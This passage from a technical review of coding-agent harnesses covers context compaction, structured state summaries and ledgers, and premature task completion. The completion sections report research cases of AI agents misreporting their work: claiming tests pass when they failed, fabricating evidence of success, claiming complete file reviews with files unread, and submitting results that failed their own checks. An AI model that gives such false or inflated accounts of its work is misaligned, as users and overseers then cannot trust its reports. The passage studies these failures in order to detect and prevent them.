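| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

In four of the five rows, the two methods solved nearly the same number of tasks, and masking was usually cheaper. In the last row, both methods solved significantly fewer tasks than keeping the full history did, and summarising scored nine points lower. That row is an exception to the paper's general conclusion that shortening does no significant harm.

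Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise make an agent stop. That would fit the "unrelated failure" example, but they did not test it directly, and Qwen3-32B's runs were longer with masking than with summaries.

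The masking window has to be tuned to the agent. A ten-turn window suited SWE-agent but worked badly in OpenHands, which keeps failed attempts in the history and so needs more turns to hold the same information. In a 50-task test on OpenHands, masking with a 58-turn window again matched summarising. Combining the two methods may work better than either alone. Lindenbauer and colleagues masked old output at first and summarised only after many more turns, which cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone. The combination also solved 2.6 percentage points more tasks than keeping the full history, but that is about one task out of 50.

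In Fan and colleagues' newer experiment, a tool for recalling hidden output made no overall difference. This also suggests that coding agents can usually do without old text, at least when the code is still on disk, though a message from the user is harder to replace.

### What a state summary should hold

A state summary is a short, maintained record of what the agent knows about the system. Unlike a general account of the conversation, it has fixed entries, so a missing one is visible. Suppose an agent is fixing refunds in an online shop and compaction begins at 14:12. A poor summary might be:

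```
Fixed the refund bug in refund.py. All refund tests pass. The server
is running the new code. test_search fails because of an old index,
which is unrelated. Next: commit and finish.
```

A better one for the same run would be:

```
Rule from user (exact words): "Do not change the database schema."
Directory:    /app/shop
Branch:       fix-refund
Changed:      refund.py, last edit 14:10, not committed
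Running:      test server, process 4127, started 13:55
Last test:    pytest tests/test_refund.py, exit status 0, 14:02
Full suite:   pytest, exit status 1, 13:40, test_search failed
Output:       /tmp/agent/refund.log, /tmp/agent/full.log
Tried:        rounding in SQL, gave wrong totals for refunds in yen
UNCHECKED:    test_search may fail because the search index is old
Next:         restart the server, then run the full suite again
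```

The times reveal two mistakes in the first version. The refund tests passed at 14:02, eight minutes before the last edit, so that result doesn't cover the current code. The server started at 13:55 and may still be running the old code, unless it reloads files automatically. The second version also restores the user's rule, presents the guess about the index as a guess, and records a failed approach. A record like that could have helped the agent in the Core War task. The second version is about 150 tokens long, by Codex's estimate of four bytes per token.

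The harness can fill in much of the summary without relying on the model's memory. At compaction, it can run `pwd`, `git branch --show-current` and `git status --short`, and copy the last test command, its exit status and its time from its own log. It has to run `pwd` in the agent's shell, because a new shell may start in a different directory. The model then needs to write only what no command can supply, such as failed approaches and open assumptions.

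Telling the agent that it is reading a summary also helps. *Wait...what was I doing?* reports that Pi, another coding agent, does this in the first sentence of the new context. An agent that knows this has at least some reason to check a detail before relying on it.

### Which entries to read again

Even an accurate summary starts to go out of date as soon as the agent runs another command. The user, a background process or a second agent can change the system too. Rereading everything before each step would use up the space compaction saved, so the agent should check the entries its next action depends on.

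| Entry | What can change it | Check | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory | `cd`, a new shell | `pwd` | Before using a relative path, above all to delete or move files |
| Branch | The user or another agent | `git branch --show-current` | Before a commit |
| Changed files | Edits, automatic formatting | `git status --short`, `git diff` | Before editing or committing |
| Running process | A crash or restart | `ps -o lstart,args -p 4127` | Before testing against it or stopping it |
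| Test result | Any later change to the code | Run the test again | Before reporting success |
| Saved output | A repeated command that overwrites it | `ls -l` on the file | Before quoting it |

The process entry is riskier than it looks, because the system can reuse a process number after the process ends. An agent that stops process 4127 without checking might shut down something else. The agent doesn't need to run a command to check the user's rule, which stays valid until the user changes it. Each summary should repeat that rule in its original words.

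*LedgerAgent* (2026) builds a strict version of this into a harness for customer-service tasks such as refunds and reservations. A program copies the results of successful read requests into a ledger, and nothing else can update it. After the agent changes an order, it has to read the order again before the ledger shows the new state. The equivalent in a terminal would be to record a new directory only after a command such as `ls -d` has found it, which would have kept Gemini CLI's missing folder out of the record. The extra reads take time, and it is harder to know what to read again after a shell command than after a change to an order, because a shell command can change many things at once.

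Masking doesn't remove this problem. Lindenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed window can keep a file's old contents in view after the agent has edited the file, just because the agent read them recently.

### Tests of state summaries and ledgers

The closest controlled test in software work is *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026). It adds a layer to mini-SWE-agent that tracks the current state of the run and uses it in two ways: it shows the state to the model, and it intervenes when the model proposes a redundant action. The experiment tried each part separately on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. These are the results with MiniMax M2.5:

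| Version | Solved | Model calls | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State view only | 385 | 21,300 | 336.4 million | $25.71 |
| Intervention only | 402 | 29,200 | 589.2 million | $30.80 |
| Both | 405 | 20,600 | 289.4 million | $23.39 |

Adding the state view to the intervention led to only three more solved tasks, a difference easily explained by chance, but it halved the input tokens and cut the cost by 24%. With the other model tested, the three versions solved 320, 321 and 321 tasks, and the state view slightly raised the cost. Showing an agent its state therefore seems to save work more reliably than it prevents failures, at least on these tasks.

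The runs were also too short to show much about compaction. With both parts switched on, the average run had about 41 model calls, and the average call contained about 14,000 input tokens. Few of these runs would have come close to filling a current model's context window.

*Omni-Decision* (2026) found a much larger benefit in agents that answer questions using several kinds of media. Its ledger tracks what evidence the agent still needs. With the ledger, accuracy was about 24 points higher than with the raw history on medium and hard questions, and about 16 points higher on easy ones. The ledger also beat a rolling summary at every difficulty level. This supports keeping open questions separate from settled ones, as the `UNCHECKED` line does, but those agents were gathering evidence rather than changing a machine. A terminal agent's ledger also has to stay correct after the agent's own commands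 change the machine, and neither experiment measured how often ledger entries were out of date.

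## Declaring a task finished on too little evidence

An agent's last decision is whether the task is done. It can still discover an outdated entry in a state summary later in the run, but if it wrongly decides that it has finished, it stops working, and the user or an automatic test has to find the mistake.

### How a check can pass on a failed task

A passing check proves that the task is done only if the condition the agent tested can't be true while the condition the user asked for is false.

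An agent may wrongly declare a task finished because it checked only part of the result. If it reads only the end of a build log, for example, it may see "Done" and miss the compiler error. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks spread across phones, Linux desktops and a simulated smart home. In one system, UFO³, a planner hands subtasks to helper agents. A helper could report in words that it had not created a result but still set its status to `FINISH`, and the planner would treat the subtask as complete.

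The agent can also look in the wrong place. In a Terminal-Bench task called gcode-to-text, it had to work out what text a 3D printer would produce from a file of movement instructions. Cheng and colleagues describe a run in which the agent searched the file for "emboss", found the label "Embossed text" and submitted that as its answer, but the test expected a code in the form `flag{...}`.

Some checks don't test anything. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, describe an agent that had to write a web page that opens an alert by itself, even after a filter has processed the page. Its page contained only a link that someone would have to click. The agent ran this:

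```
python /app/test_outputs.py && echo "SUCCESS"
```

The only output was `SUCCESS`. The file probably contained tests written for pytest. Running such a file with plain `python` usually just defines the test functions and returns zero, which is enough for `echo` to run. `pytest` would have called the functions, and it returns 5 if it finds no tests. One version of the model accepted the result and submitted the page. Another, which the researchers had trained to recover from failures, eventually suspected that no test had run. It opened the page in a real browser, waited five seconds and got no alert.

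Perhaps more often, the agent does check its work, but the check is too weak. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a filter to remove malicious scripts from web pages. It tried five attacks of its own, blocked them all and declared the filter "thoroughly tested and working". The benchmark then tried more than 400 attacks, and four groups of them got through. Even if the agent had picked its five attacks at random from the benchmark's, a filter that misses 45% of attacks would have had about a 5% chance of blocking all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so five passes would not have ruled out such a filter. The agent instead chose attacks it already knew about, which its filter was especially likely to block.

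### No warnings, but the wrong words

Cheng and colleagues illustrate premature completion with a task called overfull-hbox. LaTeX, a typesetting program, prints an "overfull hbox" warning when a line sticks out into the margin. The agent had to remove these warnings by replacing words only with synonyms listed in `synonyms.txt`.

At step 8 the agent replaced arbitrary words with shorter ones. At step 9 it saw a warning count of zero and marked the task complete, adding, "I replaced words from the provided list, which is allowed." The test failed because some of the new words were not on the list.

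Suppose the list gives "large" as the only synonym for "considerable". Either "large" or "big" could make the line fit and bring the warning count to zero, so a count of zero doesn't show whether the agent followed the rule. An agent that ignores the list is more likely to reach zero, because it has more short words to choose from. The agent needed a second check that compared each changed word with the list.

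### How often agents stop too early

Li and colleagues gave five systems the same set of tasks, with at most 50 steps each. In 58.3% of failed runs, the agent declared the task complete. In the other 41.7%, it ran out of steps or time. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published figures, on the assumption that the agent declared the task complete in every successful run.

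| System | Succeeded | Ran out of steps or time | Wrongly declared completion | Declarations that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 22.0% | 66.0% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.5% | 35.0% | 54.5% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12.0% | 33.5% | 54.5% | 18% |
| UFO³ with GPT-5.5 | 12.5% | 38.5% | 49.0% | 20% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 9.5% | 56.0% | 34.5% | 22% |

The declarations were so unreliable partly because the tasks were very hard. On easier work, the same habits would produce a much higher share of correct declarations. Qwen ran out of steps or time in more than half its runs, so its lower rate of wrong declarations doesn't necessarily show better judgement.

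When agents wrongly declared a task finished, the most common problem (45.1% of cases) was a result that existed but had the wrong content or settings. In 19.7% of GPT-5.5's cases, the model tried to save or send something but never confirmed that this had worked. Many of these tasks involved phone apps, so the figures don't transfer directly to terminal work.

Pan and colleagues analysed 146 failures on terminal tasks. They attribute 48 (32.9%) to flawed self-verification, in which the agent's own checks passed but missed cases that the benchmark tested, and 69 to compaction loss, in which the agent lost track of a requirement. The agent wrongly declared the task finished in 117 of the failed runs (80.1%). That equals the total for those two groups, so it looks as if every run in them ended in a wrong declaration.

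Training helps only partly. Xie and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to continue from its own failed attempts, which raised its pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2% to 34.8%. The trained model still recovered from at most 32% of its verification errors, in which it missed or misjudged a requirement because a check was absent, inadequate or misread. An AI judge made these assessments, and people verified them. The harness may be part of the reason, because it ends the run as soon as the agent calls `done`, leaving no chance to recover if the last check was faulty.

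### Mistaken belief or false report?

An agent can also submit work that failed its own check, even after reading the result correctly. In another of Xie and colleagues' examples, two measures of a probability distribution had to be within 0.001 of 10. The agent's check gave 10.207 for one of them and printed `Within 0.001 tolerance: False`. After more attempts, a version of the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning called the same distribution the best achievable solution and submitted it.

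Comparing the trajectory with the final message can often separate a mistaken belief from a false report:

| What the trajectory shows | Final message | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A weak check passed | "Tested and working" | Mistaken belief |
| The last test run failed | "All tests pass" | False report, or misread output |
| No test run | "I ran the tests" | False report, unless a summary wrongly recorded a test |
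| No test run | "Done" | Unclear |

The agent's written reasoning can help with the unclear cases, but it may not fully explain the agent's answer. Cheng and colleagues treat the false claim about the list in overfull-hbox as a hallucination, and the published excerpt doesn't show whether the agent had noticed it was breaking the rule.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* recommends checking every claim the agent makes to the user, including those in commit messages, against the trajectory. One of its categories is certainty without evidence, such as reporting that a background task worked without ever reading its output.

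Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs, all by 2025 models, and found that agents claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of them. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, the point after which the agent never recovered. They conclude that fabrication is a response to failure, not a cause of it.

That may be too strong. The median fabrication began at the lock-in step and only 16% began earlier, so at least 34% must have begun on that step. In those runs, the fabrication may have ended any chance of recovery, because an agent that has invented a passing result has little reason to keep looking for the error.

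Newer models still make false claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), by the Tara Research Team, tested eight proprietary models in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models in a single harness. Asked to review a set of files, the agents left at least one unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, or about 55% of all runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had read everything.

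Anthropic's own figures suggest a large improvement in at least one respect. According to Digital Applied (2026), the company's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a dishonest code summary rate of 4.6% for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. These rates aren't comparable with the 80.4%, which covers only incomplete reviews and also counts omissions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can also complete a task and still report on it falsely, for example by misdescribing the contents of a file it created.

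Asking another model to read the trajectory is not a reliable safeguard. Cheng and colleagues gave four models 300 runs that had failed their automatic tests, and a majority of the models judged 67.7% of the runs complete. The researchers take this as a sign that most steps in these runs were correct. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) suggests instead that AI judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. Some of the tests may also have been too strict.

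### Terminus 2's confirmation prompt

Terminus 2 requires the model to set `task_complete` to true twice before a task ends. After the first time, the harness returns the latest terminal text, the question "Are you sure you want to mark the task as complete?", and a warning that grading will follow and that the agent can't make any more corrections.

The confirmation step adds one query and gives the agent a chance to reconsider, but it doesn't require new evidence. In the harness's sample run on `hello.txt`, the agent confirms without running another command.

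No published experiment seems to compare Terminus 2 with and without the prompt. Pan and colleagues used this harness, so the agents in their 117 wrongly completed runs presumably confirmed that they were finished when asked. The prompt may still have helped in other runs, because any run it rescued would have counted as a success and been left out of the 117.

Xie and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison because their own harness, unlike Terminus 2, has no second question. Their base model passed 20.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks in that harness and 22.5% in Terminus 2, while the trained model passed 34.8% and 32.6%. The base model therefore did better in Terminus 2 and the trained model did worse, each by about two tasks out of 89. The harnesses also differ in other ways, so a small effect of the prompt could easily be missed.

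Training may teach models to confirm completion automatically. Pan and colleagues trained their model only on Terminus 2 runs that had passed every test, so every final confirmation in the training data was correct. The confirmation prompt might be more useful if the agent had to list each requirement, the command that checked it, and the result.

### A final check for the LaTeX task

A better final check starts from the user's requirements rather than the agent's actions. In an example from Leth (2026), *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't*, a website feature built with Claude Code reported how many pages it had submitted to search engines, but it was counting attempts, all of which the search service had rejected. Leth recommends asking for evidence and defining "done" before the work begins.

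For a task like overfull-hbox, "done" means that the document compiles, that there are no overfull-hbox warnings, and that every changed word has been replaced with a listed synonym. Suppose the project is in `/app/paper`, each line of `synonyms.txt` is a group of interchangeable single words, and the agent copied the project to `/tmp/before` before editing it. It could then save this as `/tmp/final_check.sh`:

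```
cd /app/paper || exit 1
out=$(mktemp -d)

pdflatex -interaction=nonstopmode -output-directory="$out" \
  paper.tex > "$out/screen.txt" 2>&1
echo "pdflatex: exit $?"

grep -c 'Overfull \\hbox' "$out/paper.log"
echo "grep: exit $?"

python3 /tmp/check_words.py
echo "check_words: exit $?"
```

The word check goes in `/tmp/check_words.py`:

```
import re, sys

groups = [set(re.findall(r"\w+", line.lower()))
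          for line in open("/tmp/before/synonyms.txt")]

def split(path):
    return re.findall(r"\w+|\W", open(path).read())

old = split("/tmp/before/paper.tex")
new = split("/app/paper/paper.tex")
bad = [(a, b) for a, b in zip(old, new) if a != b
       and not any({a.lower(), b.lower()} <= g for g in groups)]

print("same length:", len(old) == len(new))
print("not allowed:", bad)
sys.exit(bool(bad) or len(old) != len(new))
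```

Running `bash /tmp/final_check.sh` should print:

```
pdflatex: exit 0
0
grep: exit 1
same length: True
not allowed: []
check_words: exit 0
```

`bash` starts a new process, and the script sets its own directory, so the result doesn't depend on which directory the agent's shell is in. The document compiles into an empty folder, so an old log can't pass the check. `grep` should return 1 here because no warnings remain. If the agent had replaced "considerable" with "big", the word check would have printed that pair and returned 1. The check also reads the original synonym list, so adding "big" to the working copy wouldn't make it pass.

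The script can still miss a requirement that the agent has forgotten or misunderstood. The agent should therefore list the requirements in the user's exact words, ideally before it starts. Xie and colleagues used a model to repair failed runs for their training data. They told it to build a new test from the original task and not to reuse the failed agent's tests, but they didn't measure the effect of that instruction separately. Li and colleagues also recommend a final checklist, but they didn't test one.

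For some tasks, no short script can cover everything the user wants. The agent that wrote the script filter could have reported that the filter blocked five attacks and that the agent had not tried encoded ones. That report would have accurately described the work as incomplete, and the user could have decided whether to ask for more tests.
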